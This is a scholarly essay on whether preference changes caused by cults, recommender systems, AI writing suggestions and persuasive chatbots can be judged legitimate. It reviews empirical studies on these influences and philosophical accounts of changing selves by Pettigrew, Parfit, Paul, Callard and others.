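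Researchers can't easily tell how often such methods change tastes, because they can't assign people to cults at random. Former members can describe what the group did, but they are only the people who left. Those who stay may praise jazz because they love it or because they are afraid. A better test would be whether Elsa plays jazz when she lives alone again and nobody is listening.

### Recommenders

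A recommender system adapts to each person automatically. Suppose Finley watches a video about Miles Davis to the end. The system records this, finds other users with similar histories, and uses what they watched to estimate what Finley would watch next. This method, called collaborative filtering, is based on the assumption that people who have behaved alike will like similar things. The system puts the videos it estimates Finley is most likely to watch at the top of the page, Finley picks one, and the system updates its estimates.

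The platform controls little in Finley's life beyond which videos it offers, but every click gives it feedback on Finley's behaviour. Franklin and colleagues report that designers have largely given up systems that use users' own ratings, because these are worse at predicting what users will do. So if Finley watches six videos in a row out of boredom, the record may look the same as if Finley had loved them. Finley can see the videos on the list, but not the ones the system left out, or why.

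Franklin and colleagues think this arrangement can become self-reinforcing. Finley's preferences affect what Finley watches, watching affects those preferences, and the system responds to both. If Finley shows a slight interest in jazz, the system recommends more of it, so Finley watches more and perhaps becomes more interested. If the platform rewards the system for viewing time, a change in Finley that increases viewing also counts as a success.

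Kanwal and Tran even claim that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. This is almost exactly Finley's story, but they offer the claim as an illustration, without measurements.

Researchers have measured the effects of recommenders on political opinions more carefully, and the results are less dramatic. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that looked like YouTube and showed some people more politically slanted recommendations than others. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the Penn Computational Social Science Lab, and then answered questions about their views. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising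 effect on their opinions.

This is good evidence that half an hour of one-sided suggestions will not radicalise a typical viewer. It doesn't rule out small effects, or effects that take months to build up. It also doesn't settle Finley's case, because many people come to a political video with opinions they have held for years, while Finley had no opinion of jazz at all. The research that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that people's own choices change weak preferences most. But the experiments of Liu and colleagues did not test musical taste, so it would also be wrong to assume that recommenders have large effects on it.

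How hostile content is may matter more than its political slant. Commenting for Science Media Centre Spain on an experiment with how the platform X ranks posts, a researcher noted that changing the ideology of what people see often does little, whereas changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. The researcher warned that the size of the effect may not carry over to calmer times, because the experiment measured only short-term effects during the heated final phase of the 2024 American election.

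### Suggestions for the next few words

Writing assistants can suggest words every time a person pauses while forming a sentence. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how this affects people whose culture differs from the one the software favours. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write, in English, about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, in grey text that they could accept with one key.

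In preliminary tests the model already favoured American culture, so the researchers did not tell it to. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. No one had set out to make Indians write like Americans, so any such effect was a by-product, as Finley's jazz obsession would be if the platform were designed only to get clicks.

The suggestions changed how people wrote. The average similarity between Indian and American essays, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Indian writers moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the reverse. The clearest result came from the leave emails. A program trained to guess whether an Indian or an American had written each email was right 83 percent of the time for those written without suggestions, but only 60 percent of the time for those written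 with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55 percent of the emails written with suggestions.

Essays written with suggestions lost some detail. Indians who wrote about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those who had suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Participants could see and reject each suggestion, and they rejected most of them, but they couldn't see what they would have written on their own.

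The suggestions changed behaviour, but it is much less clear that they changed anyone's tastes. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose sushi as a favourite food, while sushi appeared in three of the 36 essays by Indians who had suggestions. If three of the 60 were going to write about sushi anyway, there was about a one in five chance that all three would land in the group with suggestions. For Christmas the difference was even smaller, 3 of 24 against 5 of 36. Agarwal and colleagues list changed cultural preferences among the effects of the suggestions in their discussion, but when presenting these numbers they call it only a possibility, and the numbers support the more cautious wording. Someone may accept "sushi" to finish a task quickly and still prefer biryani. The study lasted one session, so it also can't show whether the change in writing style persisted.

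### Chatbots

A chatbot can respond to what a person has just said. If a man objects that a sugar tax would hurt poor families, the chatbot can answer that objection, read his reply, and try something else. It controls only its own side of the conversation, but the feedback it gets is in the person's own words, which reveal more than a click does.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with unusually persuasive people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or chatbot assigned to persuade them, and then rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted less than 14 minutes. For comparison, another group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

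Compared with the neutral chat, ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders. The debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Some of them then trained for eight more hours, in which they could practise against the AI and see how it would have responded in their place, but the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

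The chatbots' main advantage seems to have been how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the trained debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. The human persuaders could tailor their arguments to each person too, so the experiment doesn't show that tailoring is useless, but it suggests that tailoring is not what put the chatbots ahead.

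The number of claims a persuader made predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. So people can know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still not know which of its claims to discount.

If people were persuaded mostly by facts, or by claims that looked like facts, then the experiment mainly changed their beliefs. Someone who already wanted shorter hospital queues, and who now thinks a certain policy would shorten them, still wants the same thing as before.

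Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour in a separate experiment. Some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, and others talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. On average, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

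In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Participants in the charity experiment got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, and whether they had talked to the AI, a canvasser or neither no longer made a detectable difference to their giving.

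A single conversation with a chatbot can affect people's opinions for most of a year, longer than earlier studies had followed such effects, but the lasting effect is small. The effect on donations faded more completely. The AI got people to give some money on one afternoon, but there is no sign that it made them more generous. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effect in ordinary life may depend on how often people talk to chatbots. Their participants were paid to talk for 15 minutes about a topic chosen for them, while many users return to a chatbot every day. The effects of repeated conversations could build on one another or fade just as fast.

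### Looking for changes of taste

The four research projects measured different things and stopped at different times.

| Study | Beliefs and opinions | Behaviour | Tastes | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, on *MTV Shuga* | HIV knowledge, stigma, views on violence | Testing, condom choices | No | About 8 months |
| Liu and colleagues, on video recommendations | Political views | Videos watched | No | Same session |
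| Agarwal and colleagues, on writing suggestions | No | Style and content of writing | Stated favourites only | Same session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on chatbots | Policy views | Donations | No | 5 to 10 months for views, 4.5 for donations |

The gap in the column for tastes has a practical cause. An experimenter can ask people about a tax before and after a conversation, all within an hour. To find out whether a feed had made people love jazz, she would have to randomly assign some of them to a feed with more jazz, leave them with it for months, then take it away and see what they played without recommendations. Asking them every week how much they liked jazz would be a bad substitute because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, people partly construct their preferences when they answer questions about them.

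She might also need to run the study for a long time. After an initial jump, the grocery habits of people who moved between American states took decades to adjust. If machines change tastes at a similar speed, an experiment lasting 23 minutes, or even ten months, would find almost no change. A single season would be long enough if Finley is typical and tastes can change in a few weeks.

Even a good study would show only an average effect. If 12 percent of people with the jazz-heavy feed became devoted listeners, compared with 4 percent of people without it, the feed would account for about two thirds of the devoted listeners in the first group. If Finley were one of them, Finley would still have no way to tell whether the feed caused the love of jazz or it would have developed anyway.

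## Whose judgement counts: the earlier self, the later self or an idealised self

Even if Finley found out that the feed caused the love of jazz, Finley would still have to decide whether to be pleased about it, and would do so as someone who loves jazz. Nobody can now consult the Finley who had no opinion. Every change of taste raises this difficulty, because it also changes the person who judges it. If the earlier and later selves disagree, it isn't obvious which to believe, or whether to look instead to an idealised self who knows more than either.

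### Ten evenings

Suppose Daniel at first values an evening of jazz at 2 and an evening of films at 5. After his weeks of listening, he values jazz at 8 and films at 4. He has ten free evenings and will spend them all on one or the other. Films are the better choice by his earlier values, 50 to 20, but jazz is by his later values, 80 to 40.

He could compromise by counting both sets of values. Let w be the weight on the earlier Daniel, somewhere between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for the later one. Then

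jazz = 20w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 60w

films = 50w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 10w

Jazz wins if w is below 4/7, and at exactly 4/7 the two tie. With equal weights jazz wins narrowly, 50 to 45, so the earlier Daniel needs rather more than half the say to get his films. (A designer who has to choose between a user's initial and final preferences faces the same problem.)

This calculation assumes that the two Daniels share a scale, so that a 5 from one means as much as a 5 from the other, but the numbers don't guarantee this. Without a shared scale, averaging their values is as meaningless as averaging a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit one. Doubling the later Daniel's numbers would leave his preferences unchanged, but jazz would then win at any weight below 8/11. At a weight of 0.6, for example, the doubling changes the winner from films to jazz.

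In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) looks for a way to put the values of a person's different selves on one scale. He prefers comparing differences in value to giving everyone's worst outcome a value of 0 and their best a value of 1, because under that proposal a man could make lemon ice cream more valuable to himself just by imagining worse tortures. Daniel might judge, for example, that the value he places on jazz has risen by as much as the difference he used to see between a good dinner and a dull one. Two comparisons of this kind are enough to fix the scale. They rely heavily on Daniel's memory, though, and in Elsa's case the cult may have tampered with her memory too.

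Even with a shared scale, Elsa's numbers could be identical to Daniel's, with 2 and 5 before the cult and 8 and 4 after it. The later Elsa would then favour jazz by the same 80 to 40, and the threshold would again be 4/7, so no single weight would let us approve of Daniel's change and reject Elsa's. Someone could give Elsa's later self less weight because of what the cult did to her, but that objection would be based on how she acquired the taste, not on the numbers.

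So approval afterwards can't by itself separate learning from indoctrination, which matters for policy as well as for cults. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea that governments may "nudge" citizens towards better choices, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge it legitimate. Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later saw a problem with this test. If a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve of the nudge only because it changed them.

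### Being glad afterwards

One reason to let the later self decide is that it has to live with the result. For simple tastes this often seems right. Pettigrew recalls telling his brother that he might learn to like broccoli. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because by then he would enjoy it.

But "I'll be glad I did it" is a weaker reason than it sounds. Pettigrew imagines choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel, knowing that he will get so caught up in either that he will be glad he chose it. Since he would be just as glad to have chosen the romance, his future gladness is no reason to prefer the thriller. If he would much rather read the romance now, he should choose it.

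Being glad also involves the wrong comparison. It depends on whether someone prefers what they got to what they would have had, when what matters is how much they like what they got. Pettigrew imagines two menus that each begin with a pill. The first pill makes him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and he is then served lemon sorbet. The second makes him hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and he is then served chocolate ice cream. He wishes for the other dessert on the first menu and is glad of the one he got on the second, but the first menu is obviously better because he gets something he loves.

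Some choices leave the later self preferring the other option, whichever one he took. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and being married if he doesn't. Bykvist concludes that how a person would feel about a life if he didn't lead it is irrelevant to what he ought to do for his own sake. If that's right, the boredom Daniel would still feel with jazz at sixty, had he never taken it up, doesn't count against jazz.

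Elsa's gladness counts for little by these standards. The cult can point out that she prefers her life to the one she left, but this doesn't show whether she gained anything. That depends on whether she values her life now more than she would have valued the other life while living it. A skilled enough cult could pass this test too, by making her happier than she would ever have been outside.

### Desires that are past and desires to come

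The earlier self's judgement has a claim to count because that self has to make the choice. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks how much weight a person should give to desires he doesn't have now. From age 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He then stopped wanting it, without thinking any less of poetry. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and says most of us would find it hard to believe that it does.

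Many desires don't raise the question, because the person wants the thing only for as long as the desire lasts. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to only if he still feels like it then. Most tastes seem to be like this. The earlier Daniel wanted to watch films because he enjoyed them, and he presumably didn't want to keep watching them once he stopped enjoying them. So he has little reason to complain if the later Daniel ignores that desire, and a low w looks reasonable.

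Other desires are harder to dismiss. Parfit imagines that he works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for it. Throughout, he wants to be one of its saviours whether or not he goes on caring about it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. If all his desires count equally, whenever he has them, he may have to go on paying for something he no longer wants. If he may ignore the old desires simply because they are past, he has to explain why future desires should count, since he doesn't have those now either.

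Future desires are harder to weigh when they depend on a change in values. Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Parfit argues that if the man finds those later values contemptible, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present ones. He has to act on the values he now believes to be justified. The man might answer that he will be wiser in twenty years, but Parfit replies that if he really thinks the later values will be better justified, he has in effect adopted them already.

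One objection is that this is arrogant, because the young man has no obvious reason to think that he happens to be right at the moment. Parfit sees some force in the objection but points out that it proves more than it was meant to. If the young man should doubt his values merely because they are his present ones, he should also doubt them merely because they are his, and give equal weight to the values of everyone else who is as likely to be right. His middle-aged self would then have no special standing.

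On Parfit's view, if Elsa thinks venerating jazz is silly when the cult invites her, she has good reason to stay away, however delighted she expects to be later. A year after joining, she may believe that nothing matters more than jazz, and then her present values give her reason to stay. Parfit allows that a change of values can be a corruption, and says that someone who expects to be corrupted should trust what he used to believe. But Elsa before and Elsa after would disagree about which of them was corrupt. Each can use Parfit's argument to work out what it is rational for her to do, but an outsider can't use it to choose between them.

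### Sharing the decision among selves

Pettigrew counts the judgement of every self, past, present and future. He compares a person to a university, which lasts for centuries but has different members at different times. In his view, the present self decides on behalf of all the selves and should choose the option with the highest weighted average value across them.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or take a job in conservation. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. Her values would stay the same if she worked in conservation. But people tend to absorb the values of their jobs and of the cultures they live in, and after some time in the police she would value police work at 10. For simplicity, Pettigrew leaves her past selves out of the sum. If her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, police work scores 3α +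 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5 whatever the weight, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

The earlier calculation had both Daniels judge the same ten evenings. Pettigrew's rule instead evaluates each future by how good it would be for the selves who would live in it. If Daniel refuses jazz and his tastes don't change, he still enjoys films at 5, so refusing scores 50. Taking up jazz scores 80 − 60w as before, but now beats refusing only if w is below 1/2. The threshold drops because jazz is now compared with film evenings for a Daniel who still loves films, rather than one who has gone off them.

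The answer then depends on how much weight each self gets, and Pettigrew thinks rationality does little to determine this. He argues that people don't have to weight all their selves equally, because doing so might make them feel alienated from their own decisions. He suggests they give more weight to selves they have more in common with, such as shared memories or values, and to past selves whose sacrifices now benefit them.

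Pettigrew uses the point about sacrifice to answer Richard Brandt, a philosopher who thought it strange to decide anything on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine spent her youth preparing to be a musician, giving up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago her values suddenly changed, and now she wants to study physics. She has an offer to do so only because of her earlier work. Pettigrew compares her to a young woman whose late grandmother gave up her own pleasures to educate her, and who considers the grandmother's wishes when deciding whether to go to university. Few people would call that unreasonable, and Pettigrew thinks Blandine may treat her earlier self with the same consideration. One objection is that the grandmother never gave up her wishes, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that the earlier Blandine never changed her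 mind either, if we think of her as a separate self who has ceased to exist.

A sudden change may also not be a change of values. Bill, another of Pettigrew's characters, has been a proud atheist all his life but wants a priest on his deathbed. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values are the same as ever and that terror is stopping him from acting on them, much as a box of chocolates can stop a dieter from acting on her concern for her health. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who visits the Vatican for the art. Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves her so much that she returns to it every day, and she leaves a believer. When she is fatally injured on the way home and calls for a priest, she is acting on her real values. Elsa in her first drugged weeks may be more like Bill. But if her love of jazz lasts for years after the drugs wear off, it becomes hard to say that the love isn't really hers.

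Weighting selves by how much they have in common with the present one gives some protection against radical change. Pettigrew's Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that in retirement he will want his children to have the money. The further his future self's values are from his present ones, the less weight that self gets, so the retired Fernando's preference can't prevail just because he feels more strongly about it. The same rule would give less weight to a future Elsa who had given up her friends, her flat and her sister.

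This protection can fail, though, because the cult moves Elsa by small steps. At each step the next Elsa is very like the present one, so she gets nearly full weight. Elsa could approve every step and still end up somewhere she would have rejected outright at the start. The rule also measures only how much a person changes, not how the change came about. If only the taste for jazz changes, the later Elsa differs from the earlier Elsa exactly as much as the later Daniel differs from the earlier Daniel.

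### Choosing before one can know

So far Daniel has known in advance that he would come to value jazz at 8, but real people rarely know such things. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that for some of life's largest choices they can't. A transformative experience changes what a person values and can't be fully assessed beforehand. Her most famous example is becoming a vampire, and her most serious is having a first child. Someone who has never been a parent doesn't know what it will be like for her, and she may come to care about different things. If so, she can't put a value on the outcome, so she can't use the usual method of weighing outcomes by their value and probability. Emigrating for good could be a transformative experience, and learning to love a kind of music that currently sounds like noise could be one on a smaller scale.

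An obvious reply is that Daniel can draw on the experience of people who have been through it. Suppose ten friends much like him listened to jazz for a month. Afterwards, six valued an evening of jazz at 8, and four still valued it at 2. Daniel could then put its expected value at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, slightly above the 5 he gets from films, without knowing what loving jazz is like. He would be treating his own future tastes as an uncertain fact, like tomorrow's weather.

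Paul answers that a person who makes a deeply personal choice this way is no longer using her own judgement. If a woman who had never wanted children had one because surveys found that parents were satisfied, she would be basing her life on averages taken from strangers. Paul suggests deciding instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one will become. This approach suits much foreign travel but is less helpful with Elsa, who might also have been curious about who she would become. A defender of Paul could say that Elsa's curiosity should count only if she knew what she was risking, including the difficulty of leaving. That is sensible, but it relies on information about the cult's methods, which the wish for discovery doesn't supply.

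The answer based on averages has a related weakness. Ten contented cult members are evidence that Elsa would be contented too, so if she counts only how satisfied people end up, more effective indoctrination strengthens the case for joining.

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that Paul leaves out the most common case, in which people move from one set of values to another gradually, not in one leap. Meanwhile they have what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which are reasons to pursue something whose value they grasp only partly and expect to grasp better by pursuing it. A student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate music can't yet hear what makes a symphony worth the effort, but she has some sense that there is more to hear. She also knows that her present reason for listening, perhaps a good mark or a wish to seem cultured, falls short of the reason she hopes to have.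 Daniel's inkling at the concert is a reason of this kind.

On Callard's account, the judge is Daniel as he learns, so neither his earlier nor his later self has to judge. As he learns, he keeps checking what he hears against his vague idea of what he was looking for. He can make mistakes and discover them.

But a cult can supply inklings too. A recruiter would tell Elsa that there is something here she can't understand yet, and would treat any later doubt as a sign that she had further to go. Callard could reply that a real learner's effort can fail. Daniel might listen for two months and conclude that there was less in jazz than he had hoped, and no one would stop him. A promise of future understanding gives Elsa a reason only while she can still find out that it was false.

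Even if that reply succeeds, it doesn't cover the many people who acquire good tastes with no inkling of them beforehand. Finley wasn't looking for anything, and neither is a child who grows up with imported television or a migrant who finds after twenty years that she wants dinner at ten at night. Callard's account explains why it was reasonable for Daniel to pursue his change. The others can't defend their changes in the same way, but it doesn't follow that those changes were bad.

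### A judge who knows everything

Because the earlier self knows too little and the later self may be the product of the change, some philosophers have appealed to a better-informed version of the person. A mild form of this is close to endorsement on reflection. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, quotes Richard Arneson's version, which is based on what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation with "full pertinent information" and no errors of reasoning.

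Peter Railton developed a well-known version of the idealised-self view in the 1980s. He described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew all about his body and circumstances would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. For Railton, what is good for a person is what his fully informed self would want his actual self to want. Railton put it this way because the two selves may need different things. For example, the informed Lonnie has no use for a medical textbook but might well want the actual Lonnie to read one.

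David Lewis argued in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully and vividly as we could. Lewis's judge has therefore pictured what living with the thing would be like, whereas Railton's has all the facts.

These theories handle part of Elsa's case well. An Elsa who knew about the drugs and foresaw losing her sister would presumably advise her earlier self not to go. But it matters which Elsa receives the information. Even with every relevant fact, the earlier Elsa might still prefer films and the later Elsa jazz. If they disagree only about what they enjoy, more facts may not resolve the disagreement.

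In the 1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no one could be the judge these theories require. To compare whole ways of life fairly, the judge needs to know what each is like from the inside. She can't learn this from written reports, for the same reason that Daniel couldn't learn to love jazz from a leaflet. Perhaps she must live each life in turn, but the experience of some lives depends on not knowing about the others. Sobel gives the example of some Amish people, whose experience of their traditional life depends partly on being unaware of the alternatives. A judge who remembers living another way will not have that experience.

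One could suppose that she forgets each life before starting the next, and remembers them all together at the end. Rosati objects that whoever does the remembering will still have a temperament. A restless person may look back on her years in a monastery as stifling, although she was at peace there. If we remove every trait that might colour her view, it is unclear whether she is still the same person, or why the original person should take her advice.

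The order in which the judge experiences the lives can also matter. Suppose people in one culture show respect by speaking little and leaving each other alone, while neighbours in another show affection by walking in without knocking. A judge who lives first in the quiet culture learns to take silence as consideration, and then finds the sociable culture intrusive. If she starts in the sociable culture, she learns to take interruptions as a sign that people care, and then finds the quiet one cold.

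Suppose she would value either culture at 6 if it came first, and that the habits she picks up there lower her value for the second by 2. If she goes to the quiet culture first, she scores it 6 and the sociable one 4. If she goes to the sociable one first, the scores are reversed. In both cases she has lived in the same two places and knows the same facts about them, but she reaches opposite verdicts. These numbers are invented, but early habits do persist. Americans who had moved between states still bought groceries that reflected where they came from fifty years after moving.

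A defender could average over the orders, but here that gives 5 to each culture and so no verdict. Or she could say that the ideal judge has an opinion only where every order leads to the same one. I think the second reply is better, though it means the judge can settle far fewer questions. Hardly any order of experiences would lead an informed Elsa to recommend the cult's methods to her earlier self, so the judge can still rule those out. But the judge may have no opinion between jazz and films, or between the quiet culture and the sociable one. Arneson's milder version, which requires only pertinent information and a clear head, rules out most of the same mistakes without anyone having to experience many different lives.

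### An offer to change everything overnight

Philosophy Talk's *Why Not Change Your Core Self?* (2019) describes a hypothetical in which someone could snap her fingers and wake up tomorrow with different tastes in food, books, colours, clothes and jokes. The article's claim that nearly everyone would refuse is a guess, not a survey result, and at least one reader commented that he would accept. The guess still seems fair, though the refusal is surprisingly hard to justify.

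Someone offered an overnight change of taste might refuse because she would have the wrong books on her shelves and friends who laughed at the wrong jokes. But most people would presumably still refuse if their friends' tastes changed too and they woke up knowing all about their new favourite authors. Liking her current tastes doesn't explain the refusal, because the switch can include liking the new ones. Having had them for a long time isn't enough either, because someone who has slept badly since childhood would give that up at once. The only explanation left is that the old tastes are *her*, which may be a basic fact that needs no explanation or may be just an entrenched bias.

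Zinke describes an extreme version of the offer, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every preference the world fails to satisfy and creates strong preferences for whatever happens to be the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, anyone plugged into the machine will passionately want it to be even. She will never be disappointed again. She may have a second-order preference against such tampering, but the machine can change her highest-order preferences first and work downwards, so that when it changes her taste in music, she no longer has any preference against the change.

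Most people recoil from this, and Zinke concludes that satisfying preferences can't be all that matters. But she doesn't think it's always wrong to change what someone wants. If a teenager with a terrible voice badly wants to be a pop star, her parents may do well to interest her in painting, or in punk. Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's actual preferences where we can and change them only where we can't. She doubts that anyone can justify the rule without appealing to something else, such as whether a person is the author of her own preferences.

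Giving weight to both the present and later selves explains part of the refusal without assuming a deep self. Suppose the new tastes would be as enjoyable as the old ones. The woman now gets 5 from an ordinary evening, and after the switch she would again get 5. But her present self values that future evening at only 2, and she would gain no extra enjoyment to offset this loss. If her present self has weight w, accepting scores 2w + 5(1 − w), which is less than 5 whenever w is above zero.

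That explanation no longer works if the offer improves. If her new tastes would bring her 8 an evening, accepting is the better choice whenever w is below 1/2, as it was for Daniel when he was deciding whether to take up jazz. Anyone who thinks Daniel was right to learn, but would refuse to acquire the same taste overnight, must care about something besides the values before and after the change. Unlike the woman offered new tastes overnight, Daniel kept his other tastes while this one changed, heard for himself what he was coming to like, and could have given up in any week.

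Part of the resistance to having one's tastes switched may be attachment to whatever one already has. Suppose a woman learns that her tastes were switched a year ago without her knowledge, and that someone can now restore her old ones, with the friends and books to match. She might well be angry about the switch, and she might also refuse to go back.

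## What people say about having their preferences changed

The woman who is angry that someone switched her tastes, but who still won't switch back, is hypothetical. Researchers can put similar questions to real people, such as migrants, schoolgirls who recently got television, and chatbot users. The answers seldom show whether these people approve of how they changed, partly because researchers have mostly asked about related matters, such as how well people know themselves, whether they would take a certain pill, or whether they liked a conversation.

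### Living abroad

In *The shortest path to oneself leads around the world*, Adam, Obodaru and colleagues (2018) studied how living abroad affects "self-concept clarity", or how definite, consistent and stable people's views of themselves are. Their example is a German employee who has always been punctual. At home he never has to find out whether he cares about punctuality or is only doing what everyone around him does. In a country where people arrive late, he has to decide whether to stay punctual. The researchers call this self-discerning reflection, and they expected it to give people a clearer sense of who they are.

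The six studies included 1,874 people in total. The first compared 148 people in the United States who had lived abroad with 148 who had not. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had lived abroad averaged 3.36 for clarity and the others 3.12, a fairly small difference of 0.29 standard deviations.

People who already know their own minds may be more likely to move, so the second study compared 136 people who had lived abroad with 125 who planned to, on average within about nine months. Those who had lived abroad scored 0.34 points higher, or 0.26 points higher after the researchers adjusted for age, personality, income and other factors. They also reported more self-discerning reflection, and adjusting for that reduced the 0.34-point gap to 0.22.

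The third study was an experiment with 116 people who had all lived abroad. Half, chosen at random, wrote about an experience abroad, and the rest wrote about one in their home country. Those who wrote about being abroad then scored 3.62 for clarity, compared with 3.26 for the others, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. So thinking about time abroad can make people report a clearer sense of self, at least for a few minutes. But since everyone had lived abroad, the experiment can't show how living abroad had affected them. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest test would be to choose at random who goes abroad.

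The other three studies took place at an American business school, where many students had lived in several countries. Among 559 students in the fourth study, clarity had a correlation of 0.10 with years spent abroad and almost no correlation with the number of countries they had lived in. Each additional year abroad was associated with a score 0.018 points higher on the five-point scale, so a student with ten years abroad would score about 0.18 points higher than one with none.

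In the fifth study, 544 students rated themselves on 60 questions about their behaviour and personality, and their classmates and coworkers rated them on the same questions. The longer students had lived abroad, the more closely their own ratings matched other people's (a correlation of 0.18). Again, the number of countries they had lived in made no difference once the researchers accounted for length of stay. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely only on students' opinions of how well they know themselves. But the effect is small. On a seven-point scale, the typical gap between a student's own ratings and other people's was about 2.64 points for a student who had never lived abroad and about 2.56 for one who had lived abroad for ten years.

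In the sixth study, of 98 international students, time abroad correlated with clarity (0.23) and with being sure what career to pursue (0.20). The number of countries they had lived in was not related to either.

People can have a clear sense of self without approving of how they have changed. A migrant could be certain that she has become more impatient since she moved, and dislike it. The questions about reflection come closer to measuring endorsement, since one is whether people have worked out which values they "really care about" and which they merely grew up with. But someone who answers yes may have kept her old values, adopted new ones, or done some of each. Adam and colleagues cite interviews with American executives back from foreign postings, some of whom said their American values had grown stronger. One had become "much more of a patriot". He presumably had a clearer sense of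 self than before, but that hardly shows that he approved of the culture he had been living in.

It is also uncertain whether reflection produces the clarity. The researchers tested the reverse order, in which clarity leads people to report more reflection, and it also fitted the data in the second and third studies, though less well. The two sets of questions overlap, because someone who is sure who she is will probably also say that she has worked out what she values. And the punctual German may have had no view about punctuality to discover until he had to choose, and the choice may have created one. Adam and colleagues allow that life abroad may involve creating a self as well as finding one.

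Most of the people in these studies probably went abroad willingly, and the researchers suspect that a bad experience could weaken or reverse the effect. The results are not good evidence about refugees, or about people whose surroundings changed while they stayed at home.

### Television in Fiji

Television reached Nadroga, a province of Fiji, in 1995. Fijians there had traditionally admired large, strong bodies, and hosts urged guests to eat and become fat. Researchers surveyed teenage girls at two secondary schools within weeks of the first broadcasts and surveyed girls at the same schools again in 1998. The share with worrying scores on a questionnaire about eating rose from 12.7 to 29.2 percent. None of the 63 girls in the first survey had made herself vomit to control her weight, but seven of the 65 in the second had. By then 74 percent of the girls felt too big or fat at least some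 of the time.

Each survey covered a different, small group of girls. Fiji was also changing in other ways, as families who had grown their own food came to depend on wages. So television may be only part of the explanation. But in interviews with 30 of the girls in 1998, 77 percent said television had influenced how they saw their own bodies.

In *Television, Disordered Eating, and Young Women in Fiji* (Becker, 2004), the 30 girls spoke mostly with enthusiasm. One liked the American drama *Beverly Hills, 90210* because it taught her what she should and should not do. Another admired an investigator in *The X-Files* for her courage and her good job. Three wanted to become flight attendants and thought they would have to be slim. Others said losing weight would make them less lazy and more useful at home, although Fijians had traditionally associated a large body with the ability to work.

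A few were critical. One girl said her peers started diets they could not control and got sick. Another complained that people who watched all night were useless the next morning.

One girl who was interviewed held both views. She loved *Xena: Warrior Princess*, whose heroine fights men and wins, and used it in arguments with her brothers to prove that girls were their equals. She said the people on television were helping her and others. But she had also made herself vomit to lose weight, and she said Fijians now felt it was bad "to have this huge body". She had acquired several new preferences at once and had good reason to endorse some and not others, so a yes or no answer about whether she approved of television's influence would have left out part of what she thought.

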